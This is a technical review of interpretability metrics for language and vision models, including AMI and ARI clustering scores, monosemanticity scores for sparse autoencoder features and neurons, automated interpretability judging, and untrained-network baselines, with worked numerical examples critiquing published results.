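The benchmark has only 943 distinct dictionary forms, so some words occur in more than one study. Clustering each study separately keeps these repeats from distorting the agreement scores. For example, suppose two studies used the same ten categories, with 50 items per category in each study, and someone pooled the items but kept 20 separate labels. A model that sorted all 1,000 items perfectly by meaning, then randomly split each group in two to make 20 clusters, would have an AMI of only about 0.76.

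Separate clustering also keeps the larger categories from dominating the score. In a pooled ARI, an average category from the 1975 study would have about 100 times as many pairs as one from 1973. But with separate clustering, the 48-item study counts as much as the 552-item study in the final average, although its scores are much noisier. By a rough calculation, the AMI of a random clustering has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the 48 items and 0.005 for the 552.

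Other studies use equally small word lists. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) clusters 68 words into six groups and uses ARI as the main score. The ARI of random clusters of equal size would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a difference of a few hundredths between two models could easily be due to chance.

### Conflicting scores for static embeddings

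An appendix to *From Tokens to Thoughts* lists static AMI scores for every model and study. All are below 0.30, far lower than 0.45. The mean over models is about 0.08 on the 1975 items, and BERT-large averages 0.21 over the three studies. The first version of the paper has the same table, so it may predate a change in method.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used the same words and got static AMIs of 0.06 to 0.12 for eight models, and 0.30 to 0.49 at the best layer. Their method differed somewhat, in that they pooled the three studies, used K-medoids (a relative of k-means that works from pairwise distances), and took the larger entropy as the maximum in the AMI formula. Using the larger entropy instead of the average lowers a score by at most half, so their static scores would still be below 0.25 with the average, and this choice alone can't explain the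 gap. The static figure of 0.45 is therefore doubtful. The best-layer figure of 0.55 is closer to what Bolik and colleagues found.

### Do the indices rank models alike?

The same appendix table also gives NMI and ARI. These are some of its rows:

| Model | "NMI", 1975 | AMI, 1975 | ARI, 1975 | AMI, 1978 | ARI, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| BERT-large | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
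| RoBERTa-large | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| T5-large | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The column labelled NMI includes a value of −0.07, but ordinary NMI is never negative. Ordinary NMI also can't be lower than AMI if both use the same normalizer, because AMI subtracts the same positive amount from the numerator and the denominator. Subtracting the score of a random clustering from NMI could not produce −0.07 if all 552 items were included, because a random clustering of them into ten groups has an NMI of only about 0.03. It seems best to ignore this column.

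AMI and ARI rank the models similarly. On the 1975 items, the same five models score highest on both indices, and the rank correlation over all models is about 0.86. The ranking depends more on which study's items are used than on the index. By AMI, DeBERTa-large ranks first on the 1975 items but twelfth on the 1978 items.

The sizes of the scores differ much more. On the 1978 items, T5-large and RoBERTa-large have almost the same AMI (0.09), but T5-large's ARI is only a quarter of RoBERTa-large's. One possible cause is that k-means sometimes puts most items into one large cluster. Suppose 100 items belong to ten equal categories, and a clustering puts 18 of them into nine correct pairs and the other 82 into one cluster. Its AMI is 0.08 because the nine small clusters are pure, but its ARI is only 0.002 because nearly all the pairs of items that share a cluster are in the large one. Reporting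 the cluster sizes would show whether this happened.

### The number of clusters and the best layer

Setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories removes one source of bias, since no model can raise its score by producing more clusters than another. It also supplies part of the answer, because the number of categories comes from the human labels. A model whose representations separate land birds from sea birds more sharply than fruits from vegetables will score lower as a result, even if both distinctions are sensible.

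Varying the number of clusters shows how much that choice affects the results. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) first uses as many clusters as there are emotion labels, then tries every number from 2 to 35 and records how many are needed to get close to the highest AMI. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) finds that its results are stable when the number is chosen using an internal measure of cluster separation. Replacing its clustering algorithm with k-means left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

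Choosing the layer whose clusters best match the human labels can raise the score by luck. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) clusters the weight vectors of probes for different kinds of harmful content in each of 32 layers, and compares the clusters with broader human categories. The ARI averages 0.0003 over the layers, but the best layer has 0.072. Chance alone could explain that score, because the 32 scores have a standard deviation of 0.033, and the highest of 32 independent random scores with that spread would average about 0.07. The paper gives all the scores and concludes that the clusters don't match the categories.

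For the psychology words, luck should add much less. If all the layers were uninformative and independent, the best of 32 would have an average AMI of about 0.01 on the 552 items and 0.1 on the 48. For the mean of the three studies, it would be less than 0.04. So most of a best-layer score of 0.55 must come from real structure. Still, comparing the best of several dozen layers with a single static embedding isn't fair. Researchers could instead choose the layer using one of the three studies and report its score on the other two.

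The size of the search also affects Bolik and colleagues' comparison of ordinary representations with SAE features. They measured the similarity of two words by the IoU of the sets of SAE features active on them, then clustered the words again. Only 4 of 35 SAEs had a higher best-layer AMI than the model's ordinary representations. All four belong to Gemma 3 models, which have six SAEs each and therefore more chances of a high score. Some of the other SAEs were available for only a few layers, which may have lowered their best scores. Even so, the results give no sign that clustering by SAE features brings a model's clusters closer to human categories.

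### What does an AMI of 0.55 mean?

Clusterings with different proportions of words in the right cluster can have nearly the same AMI, so an AMI of 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of the words are in the right cluster. Suppose 550 words belong to ten equal categories. If 24% of the words land in random wrong clusters, the AMI is about 0.55. If the clustering instead recovers four categories perfectly and scatters the other six at random over the remaining clusters, the AMI is 0.53, even though only half of the words are in the right cluster and the clustering contains no information about the differences between those six categories. The contingency table would distinguish these two cases.

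An AMI of 1 may also be the wrong target. The 1973 study includes "bat" as an atypical bird, and the 1978 study includes "bandaid" as an atypical item of clothing. A model would have to group bats with birds to get a perfect score. Shani and colleagues use the typicality ratings only in a separate test, so the AMI penalizes a misplaced bat as much as a misplaced robin.

When people sort items, their agreement varies widely by task. *HUME* (2025) had pairs of annotators group 30 items each. Their ARI was 0.91 for cities, 0.42 for Reddit discussions and −0.001 for academic papers. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, human experts reached an ARI of only 0.33 on statements about Danish policy, which was still higher than any model's. A model with an ARI of 0.4 would therefore be far below human agreement on cities but about equal to it on Reddit discussions. Participants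 in the psychology studies rated words against given categories, so their data don't provide a comparable human score for sorting.

AMI also doesn't measure structure within a category. To test whether models capture that structure, Shani and colleagues correlated human typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each word and its category's name. The correlations were below 0.2 for most models. BERT-large did better with static embeddings, at 0.25 to 0.38 across the three studies, but at the layer with its highest AMI the correlations were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. So the layer that best separates the categories can be a poor choice for studying typicality. Word2Vec, a much older method for representing words, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.44.

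A low AMI doesn't prove that a model fails to encode a category, either. K-means finds the groupings that account for the most variation in the representations, but the model may encode the category along a direction in which they vary much less. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* makes the same point about emotion labels. A trained probe would better test whether the representations contain the category information at all.

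### Counting clusters that pass a threshold

An older method scores each cluster separately. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's representations of about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters. They counted a cluster as matching a human concept if at least 90% of its tokens had that concept's label. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, and less than 10% matched each of the other types of label.

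Purity is also based on the share of a cluster's tokens that have its most common label. It averages these shares, weighted by cluster size, while the threshold method counts how many are high enough. Neither method penalizes splitting a category. In the twelve-word example, only the cluster of two colours passes the threshold, so the score is one third. With twelve one-word clusters, the score is 100%. The AMI does penalize splitting. If 1,000 clusters of equal size were all pure, and the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.5 bits, every cluster would pass the threshold but the AMI would be only about 0.5.

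Broader labels also tend to raise the score, because merging labels can create matches but never remove them. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser categories than the original tags. They may well be right, but some increase was likely anyway. Merging the tags at random into nine groups of similar size would show how much of the increase depends on grammar.

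Chance matches are less of a concern here than for purity with tiny clusters, because an average cluster has about 210 tokens. A random group of that size would almost never reach 90% for a label that covers half of the text. But the 90% cut-off loses information, since a cluster that is 89% nouns counts the same as one that is 10% nouns.

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the 90% threshold and the same label types to seven models. Depending on the model, between 43.6% and 72.4% of the clusters matched at least one concept. Adding more labels can raise this overall score but never lower it, and the score combines very different kinds of match. The two multilingual models scored highest, but many of their matches were for short strings of letters, which Sajjad and colleagues attribute to how these models break words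 into small pieces.

The printed formula divides the overlap by the size of the human concept instead of the size of the cluster, which would make the 90% threshold apply to recall. This is probably a mistake, because up to a quarter of a model's clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, and a cluster of about 250 tokens couldn't contain 90% of all the nouns in a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

The threshold method doesn't need a partition of the words into categories, so a cluster of country names can match both "country" and "capitalized". It also makes the clusters that match nothing easy to examine. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators to look at 279 clusters, and the annotators found 87% meaningful, with substantial agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.61). Many of these clusters were finer than any standard label. For example, BERT had separate clusters for decimal numbers used as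 percentages and as amounts of money, which a part-of-speech tagger would label identically.

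## What do monosemanticity scores measure?

A feature can respond to a single concept that is on nobody's list of labels, as BERT's separate clusters for percentages and sums of money suggest. Monosemanticity scores try to measure how single-minded a feature is, in most cases without any list. But researchers use the name for several different quantities, two of which even share the abbreviation MS. Four recent scores differ as follows:

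| Score | A high value means that | Human labels | Penalizes missed cases | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score (MS) | the inputs that excite the feature look alike | no | no | an image encoder |
| Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) | the same other features fire on those inputs | no | no | none |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | a classifier needs this feature and few others | yes | yes | a trained classifier |
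| Automated interpretability score | a language model can predict firing from a description | no | depends on the sample | an explainer and a judge |

### Similar inputs

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, defined the MonoSemanticity score for image features. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The feature's activations are put on a scale from 0, for the image where it is weakest, to 1, for the image where it is strongest. With $\tilde a_n$ as the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is a weighted average of similarity over all pairs of different images:

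$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature that fires on 1% of images could then never score above about 0.0001, but the paper reports scores of 1.00, so the weighted average is presumably what Pach and colleagues computed.)

Suppose 10,000 images include 100 koalas and 100 hockey scenes. Any two koala images have a similarity of 0.9, as do any two hockey images, and every other pair has 0.01. The table compares MS with the detector metrics for the label "koala". A feature counts as firing when its activation is above zero.

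| The feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all koalas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 of the koalas | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| all koalas and 11 hockey scenes | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| all koalas and all hockey scenes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| all koalas and 100 unrelated images | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| koalas at full strength, all other images at half strength | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

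MS resembles precision in that missing 90% of the koalas does not lower the score. Because MS is computed over pairs of images, it falls roughly with the square of precision when the wrong firings have nothing in common. It falls less when the wrong firings resemble each other, as the hockey scenes do.

The choice of images affects the MS, even though the prevalence of koalas isn't in the formula. A feature that fires at random has an expected MS equal to the average similarity of all pairs of images in the collection. If the collection contained only koalas, every feature would score 0.9.

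The last row of the table matters for comparing SAE features with a model's original units, which are seldom exactly zero. The half-strength activations on 9,900 images outweigh those on the koala images, so MS is close to the average similarity of all pairs, even though the unit would detect koalas perfectly with a cut-off above one half. Pach and colleagues report that the best original unit in each of five layers of CLIP, an image-and-text model, has an MS of 0.01. The best SAE feature has at least 0.57, even if the SAE has no more features than the layer has dimensions. They conclude that sparse training separates concepts, which may well be true, but some of the gap probably comes from the rescaling. Setting each unit's weaker activations to zero before computing MS would make the comparison fairer.

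Pach and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score (MS) with human judgement by showing crowd workers the 16 most activating images for each of two features and asking which set looked more similar and focused. The majority of three workers agreed with MS on 56% of questions when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and on 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Guessing would give 50%, so a small difference in MS is a poor guide to people's choices. The workers also never saw images that activated a feature only weakly, although those images can make up most of the weight in MS.

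The choice of encoder can change the score even more. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity of images from a standard collection was 0.07 with DINOv3, an image model, and 0.52 with CLIP, whose vectors all point in somewhat similar directions. If these averages are taken as chance levels, an MS of 0.60 is 57% of the way from chance to 1 with DINOv3, but only 17% with CLIP. When they used each model as its own encoder, CLIP's features always had the highest MS. The difference in chance levels could largely explain this.

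### Similar sets of active features

Filus and Pokuciński's own score needs no encoder. They count a feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. If $B_n$ is the set of features active on image $n$, and $A_k$ is the set of images on which feature $k$ is active, then

$$\text{TMS}_k = \text{average over pairs } n, m \text{ in } A_k \text{ of } \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

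This is the IoU between two images' sets of active features. The name comes from Amos Tversky's psychological model of similarity, which also allows unequal weights for the features that only one image has. The reasoning is that a feature for bird wings should usually fire together with features for beaks and feathers, while a feature that responds to several unrelated concepts should fire with a more varied set of features.

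That reasoning works less well for concepts that occur in many contexts. A feature for the colour red might fire on cars, apples and dresses, and would then have a low TMS even though it responds only to red. A feature that fired on both hockey sticks and ice could have a high TMS, because the two usually appear in the same pictures. Like MS, TMS doesn't count the images that a feature misses.

TMS depends heavily on how many features can fire at once. With only one active feature per image, any two images in $A_k$ have identical sets of active features, so every feature that fires has a TMS of 1, even if it responds to unrelated concepts. With ten active features per image, two images that share only feature $k$ have an IoU of 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. It seems safest to use TMS only to compare SAEs with the same number of active features per image.

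For SAEs trained on DINOv3, TMS and MS mostly agree, with a rank correlation across features above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. Filus and Pokuciński also show a feature that responds to animals, textures, boats and food, and has a TMS of 0.05 but an MS of about 0.3. The correlations varied more for CLIP, whose encoder inflates MS.

### Scores that start from known concepts

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) of Härle and colleagues (2025) requires labelled concepts. According to Filus and Pokuciński, it is based on how much a concept classifier's performance changes when features are removed or added. A monosemantic feature should be hard to replace, and adding other features should improve the classifier little.

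This penalizes missed cases. In the earlier example, 100 of the 200 tokens start with L, and one feature fires on the 70 lowercase ones and another on the 30 uppercase ones. A classifier that uses only the lowercase feature classifies 170 tokens correctly, for an accuracy of 0.85. Adding the uppercase feature raises the accuracy to 1, and this gain counts against the lowercase feature even though that feature never fires on a wrong token. An exact copy of a feature would also count against it, because removing either one would not lower the classifier's accuracy.

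Prevalence affects the result if performance is measured by accuracy. If only 1% of tokens started with L, the lowercase feature alone would reach an accuracy of 0.997, and the uppercase feature could add only 0.003. Balancing the classes first would give a very different result.

When researchers know every concept in the data, as in artificial models, they can use something simpler. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's response to its strongest concept by the sum of its responses to all concepts:

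$$r = \frac{\max_j h_j}{\sum_j \max(0, h_j)}$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation when only concept $j$ is present. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A neuron that responds to koalas with strength 1 and to hockey with strength 0.25 has a score of 0.8, however often each occurs. MS would hardly register the hockey if it were rare enough.

The other score abbreviated MS appears in *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025). It takes the inputs that show a concept and averages the squared distance between the neuron's activation $z$ and its overall mean $\bar z$, divided by the variance $S^2$:

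$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z \in C} \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

Here $C$ is the set of activations on those inputs. For a neuron that fires with strength 1 exactly when the concept is present, the score equals $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the concept's prevalence. A perfect detector therefore scores 99 for a concept in 1% of inputs and 3 for a concept in 25%. This score shares an abbreviation with Pach and colleagues' score but is otherwise unrelated to it.

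### Predicting firing from a description

To compute an automated interpretability score, one language model (the explainer) describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another (the judge) uses only that description to predict how the feature behaves on new texts. A low score can mean that the feature mixes several concepts, but it can also mean that the description is poor or the judge is weak.

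Monosemanticity scores come closer to measuring whether a short description fits a feature than whether the feature represents a single concept. For example, "fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles" accurately describes a feature that responds to two unrelated concepts. A judge could use that description to predict the feature's activations very well, so the feature could still get a high score.

The choice of test texts can let a wrong description pass. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) suppose that the Socrates feature fires on about 0.01% of tokens. A uniform sample of 1,000 tokens then has a 90% chance of containing no firing. On such a sample, even if the explainer's description mentioned only Socrates, the judge would predict "does not fire" for every token and be right every time. Features that fire on nearly every token have the opposite problem, because the sample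 contains no inputs on which they don't fire.

In an older method, the judge gives a level from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, where 10 is the feature's largest activation. A single outlier can then hide most differences between activations. If the largest activation is 50 and ordinary activations lie between 1 and 4, ten equal bins would put them all in the same bin as zero.

Zhang and Wang's alternative is a ranking test. They divide the inputs into low, medium and high groups by the feature's activations, and each question contains one example from each group. The judge must put the three in order using only the description. The score is the share of questions with exactly the right order. Three examples have six possible orders, so guessing would score about 17%.

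This detects the incomplete description. Suppose the high example mentions Socrates half the time and Los Angeles the other half, and the judge can only guess the order of the remaining two. The full description would score 0.50. The one without Los Angeles would score 0.33, because the judge has to guess the whole order whenever the high example mentions Los Angeles.

The example also shows that a judge must know how strongly a feature fires, as well as when, to do well on the test. A feature could respond only to Arabic text, but with a strength that no description predicts. A judge who always recognised the weakest example and guessed the order of the other two would score 50%. Zhang and Wang consider this sensitivity to strength an advantage. They made 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped high and medium activation. The correct description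 scored higher for all 80 features in the ranking test, for 67 when the task was to predict activation levels, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no methods.

Equal sampling from the three groups removes the direct effect of prevalence. But like top-and-random sampling, it will rarely catch a description that is somewhat too broad, because such a description will rarely fit the low example.

### More than 600 SAEs

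Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. They grouped the features by dominance, the share of the total activation that a feature supplies:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

averaged over inputs $x$. The most dominant quarter of features had an average ranking accuracy of 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. Measured from the chance level of 17%, that is 54% and 57% of the way to a perfect score.

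The difference is small but probably real. It went in the same direction in 65% of the SAEs, and a test across all of them gave a p-value of about $7 \times 10^{-8}$. The result for any single SAE is much less certain because there were fewer than 50 features per SAE on average.

The deficit for dominant features remained when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing rates. They also found it with longer descriptions, and when they combined two explainers with two judges on six SAEs. Matching firing rates matters because dominant features could be harder to rank. A feature that fires on most tokens gives the judge three examples that differ only in degree, while for a rare feature the low example usually shows nothing relevant.

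They also looked for the deficit without a judge, using 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts. They measured how consistently each feature's firings stayed within one concept, correcting for prevalence but not penalizing missed cases. Dominant features again scored lower overall, so the main result is probably not due only to the language models' difficulty in describing such features.

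### Which features count in the average?

Papers usually summarise a dictionary by averaging its features' scores with equal weights. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang tested, the ten most frequently firing features typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. But ten features make up only 0.25% of an equally weighted average in a dictionary of 4,000 features, and 0.008% in one of 128,000.

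An unweighted average can hide low scores among the most active features. As an extreme example, suppose 100 of 10,000 features account for 30% of all activation and have a ranking accuracy of 0.40, while the others have 0.65. The unweighted average is 0.65, but weighting by activation lowers it to 0.58. The weighted average better reflects what a researcher would encounter when tracing which features contribute to an output.

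The measured gap is smaller on average. The unweighted mean over all features is about 63.5%, only 1.7 points above the mean for the dominant quarter. Weighting by activation could lower the overall mean by more than 1.7 points if the most dominant features within that quarter score worst. But the weighting can change which type of SAE looks best. The types below differ mainly in their rule for which features may fire.

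| Type of SAE | Most dominant quarter | Other features | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | 59.5% |

TopK is 3.6 points better than Gated by the unweighted average, but 1.6 points worse for the most dominant features. BatchTopK ranks first on both, though its lead over Standard ReLU shrinks from 4.6 points by the unweighted average to 1.0 for the most dominant features. Gated SAEs and one other type showed no significant deficit, but Zhang and Wang think this might only be because these SAEs have more active features per input.

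Reporting the best feature instead of an average can also mislead. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, the highest MS at one layer rose from 0.61 to 1.00 as the dictionary grew from 1 to 64 times the layer's width, which on its own would suggest that wider dictionaries are always better. Some of that rise could be luck, since a feature that fired on only two nearly identical photographs would score about 1. In the last layer, where Pach and colleagues plotted every feature's score, scores rose until the dictionary was 4 times the layer's width, then fell, eventually below those of the smallest dictionary.

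### Different inputs with the same effect

All of the scores so far measure what makes a feature fire. Two features can seem clearly separate on these scores but have nearly the same effect on the model's output. In an SAE for a small language model, Zhang and Wang found one feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The features fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, an IoU of 0.02. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations where neither feature fired, both directions raised the probability of the word "aim" by similar amounts, and their overall effects on the output were almost identical.

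They call this feature sharding. Each feature could have an excellent monosemanticity score even if the dictionary contains two features for what is arguably one thing. Dominant features are again the most affected. In the median SAE, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates, judged by direction, as the average active feature.

Shone and Dunlap give an example of the reverse. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce "John" both when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These prompts have little in common, so a score based on input similarity would class the neuron as mixed, even though it has a single function when judged by its output.

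### Do 90% of neurons have one main job?

Recent claims about neurons depend on the same choices. A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and counts every pole equally.

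In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most lenient measure. The model, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since, so we can't use the two figures to measure how much more interpretable neurons themselves have become.

Scoring a neuron's two poles separately gives very different results from scoring the whole neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 100 koalas, −1 on the 100 hockey scenes and 0 on the other 9,800 images. Each pole detects one concept perfectly. But the whole neuron's Pearson correlation with "koala" is only 0.71, and its MS is 0.01, because rescaling puts the 9,800 neutral images at half strength. Counting whole neurons instead of poles would also lower the share that respond to only one concept. If 90% of poles responded to one concept, independently of each other, 81% of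 neurons would respond to one concept on each side, and most of those would presumably respond to two different concepts in total.

There is still a good reason to separate positive and negative activations. As Shone and Dunlap explain, a neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state. A negative activation therefore has the opposite effect of a positive one, and it would be strange to require both to mean the same thing.

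Weak activations also affect how monosemantic a neuron appears. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single role depends on how weak an activation one counts. In the sets examined more closely, the share that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97% when considering strong activations. A metric that weights by activation could lead to a different conclusion, because weak activations can greatly outnumber strong ones. If a neuron has 100 activations of strength 1 and 1,000 of strength 0.2, pairs of strong activations make up only a ninth of the weight in MS.

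The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as ordinary growth from one job into neighbouring ones. But under the label "contains iy", every firing on "do it yourself" is a false positive, so precision and F1 would fall. A neuron with one main job could also count towards the 90% while missing most examples of its concept, which would lower F1 too.

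Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or fewer is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons or poles. A case counts only if the neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once. The neuron for "John" doesn't add to the figure, and neither would a neuron that contributed one concept when positive and another when negative. The figure therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons are monosemantic, and it doesn't conflict with Cammarata's estimate that 10% of poles lack one main job.

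Tigges and colleagues also put a neuron's role in the model ahead of the similarity of the texts that activate it. They find that most neurons have either a single role or one role that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Judging roles by their effect gives little weight to second roles that are rare or unimportant. Their descriptions are 95% accurate against random text, but the F1 on ordinary text would be much lower. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and its description misses 5% of those and wrongly fits 5% of the rest. Only 16% of the passages that fit the description would then make the neuron fire, and the F1 would be 0.28.

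The sample can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Some models are divided into experts, groups of neurons that process only the tokens a router sends them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the neurons in experts look unusually selective when measured on those tokens. In two models, the neurons looked nearly as selective when k-means, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the grouping. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model with experts that Tigges and colleagues studied, and expects the result could differ there. A labelling study is planned to test Cammarata's 90% directly.

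## Do the scores tell trained features from random ones?

A feature can agree perfectly with a label even if the network has learned nothing about the concept. In a typical language model, every occurrence of the token "papers" enters the network as the same vector. Even with random weights in all later layers, the vectors in those layers still depend on the token, so an SAE trained on them can have a feature that fires on every "papers" token and no others. This feature has an F1 of 1 for the label "papers". If "papers" makes up 0.1% of tokens, shuffling the labels lowers the F1 to about 0.001. Correcting for this chance agreement leaves the feature's score at 1.

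Shuffling labels destroys every connection between labels and inputs, so any feature that responds to something related to the concept will beat a shuffled-label baseline. A random network is a stricter baseline because it keeps much of the structure of its input and lacks only what training adds. The untrained vision network, for example, scored higher than all 1,000 length-matched shuffles.

If a score measures learned concepts, it should fall when researchers replace trained features with untrained ones. They use several baselines for this, which support different claims:

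| Baseline | What is random | A score above the baseline suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, or random activations | which labels go with which activations | the feature carries information about the concept |
| Untrained SAE | all of the SAE's weights | training the SAE helped |
| Frozen SAE | some of the SAE's weights | training those weights helped |
| SAE trained on a random network | the network's weights | training the network helped |

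### Untrained SAEs on bird photographs

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested several scores in this way in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on embeddings from the image models CLIP and DINOv2, where each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole image. The labels came from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they found the feature, or group of up to three features, with the highest F1, then averaged F1 over the labels.

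With CLIP, this matching score dropped clearly on both datasets when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs. The MonoSemanticity score (MS), which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, hardly changed. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which is based on a trained classifier, hardly changed on CUB but did change on COCO.

The result for MS is weaker evidence against the metric than it seems. Even a feature that fires at random can have a high MS if all the images are similar, as photographs of birds may be. Klotz and colleagues also acknowledge that MS was designed for single features, whereas they averaged it over a whole SAE. Such an average could hide a small group of excellent features. Still, papers report such averages, and the test suggests that a high average MS is not evidence of learning.

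CKNNA measures how well an SAE preserves which images are close to each other in the embedding. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones, which is not very surprising, since random projections tend to preserve distances. This result means CKNNA can't be used to measure interpretability.

Matching features to labels doesn't always distinguish trained features from random ones either. When Klotz and colleagues selected features by their raw activations instead of by whether they fired, the trained SAEs scored barely higher than the untrained one on CUB. With one feature per attribute, the trained SAEs scored lower than the untrained one.

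The untrained SAE's F1 rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 features, for both image models and both datasets. Part of the increase is luck, because more features give more chances of a high score. But an untrained feature is also a random direction in the embedding, and some random directions point partly towards a concept. In 384 dimensions, the size of the DINOv2 embeddings, the best of 128 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with a given concept direction, and the best of 4,096 has about 0.18. Such a feature carries a little real information about the concept, so scoring on held-out images removes the luck but not the advantage from this partial alignment.

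### Subtracting a baseline without rescaling

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's F1 from the trained SAE's F1. They don't rescale the difference the way kappa and the ARI do, so a perfect dictionary scores 1 minus the untrained SAE's F1 instead of 1. This maximum falls as the dictionary grows.

Suppose two dictionaries each have perfect detectors for half of the concepts on a list. For the other half, each has only the matches an untrained SAE would also have, with an F1 of 0.10 in the smaller dictionary and 0.30 in the larger one.

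| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained F1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Trained F1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Difference divided by (1 − untrained F1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both dictionaries detect the same share of concepts, but the raw score is higher for the larger one and the difference is higher for the smaller one. Rescaling the difference by division recovers that share exactly. With imperfect detectors, rescaling would still remove most of the bias. If the detectors had an F1 of 0.80, the differences would be 0.35 for the smaller dictionary and 0.25 for the larger, and the rescaled scores would be 0.39 and 0.36.

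Subtracting the baseline does not distort comparisons between SAEs with the same size, labels and matching method, because they share a baseline. A difference that rises with dictionary size is also trustworthy, because the baseline rises too and lowers the maximum possible difference. A falling difference is harder to interpret. On CUB with CLIP, the difference peaked at 256 features for Matryoshka SAEs and at 512 for BatchTopK, then declined, and some of that decline could come from the subtraction. The subtraction probably does not explain all of it, because reconstruction error on test images also grew with dictionary size for both types, which suggests overfitting. Differences on CUB and COCO are not directly comparable, because the two datasets have different baselines and therefore different maximums.

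### Edited images

A feature can match a label because it detects something that usually occurs with the concept. Klotz and colleagues found a feature matched to "sports ball" whose four most activating images all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. If most balls in the data are tennis balls, such a feature could have a good F1 and beat an untrained SAE, but it would probably keep firing if someone erased the ball.

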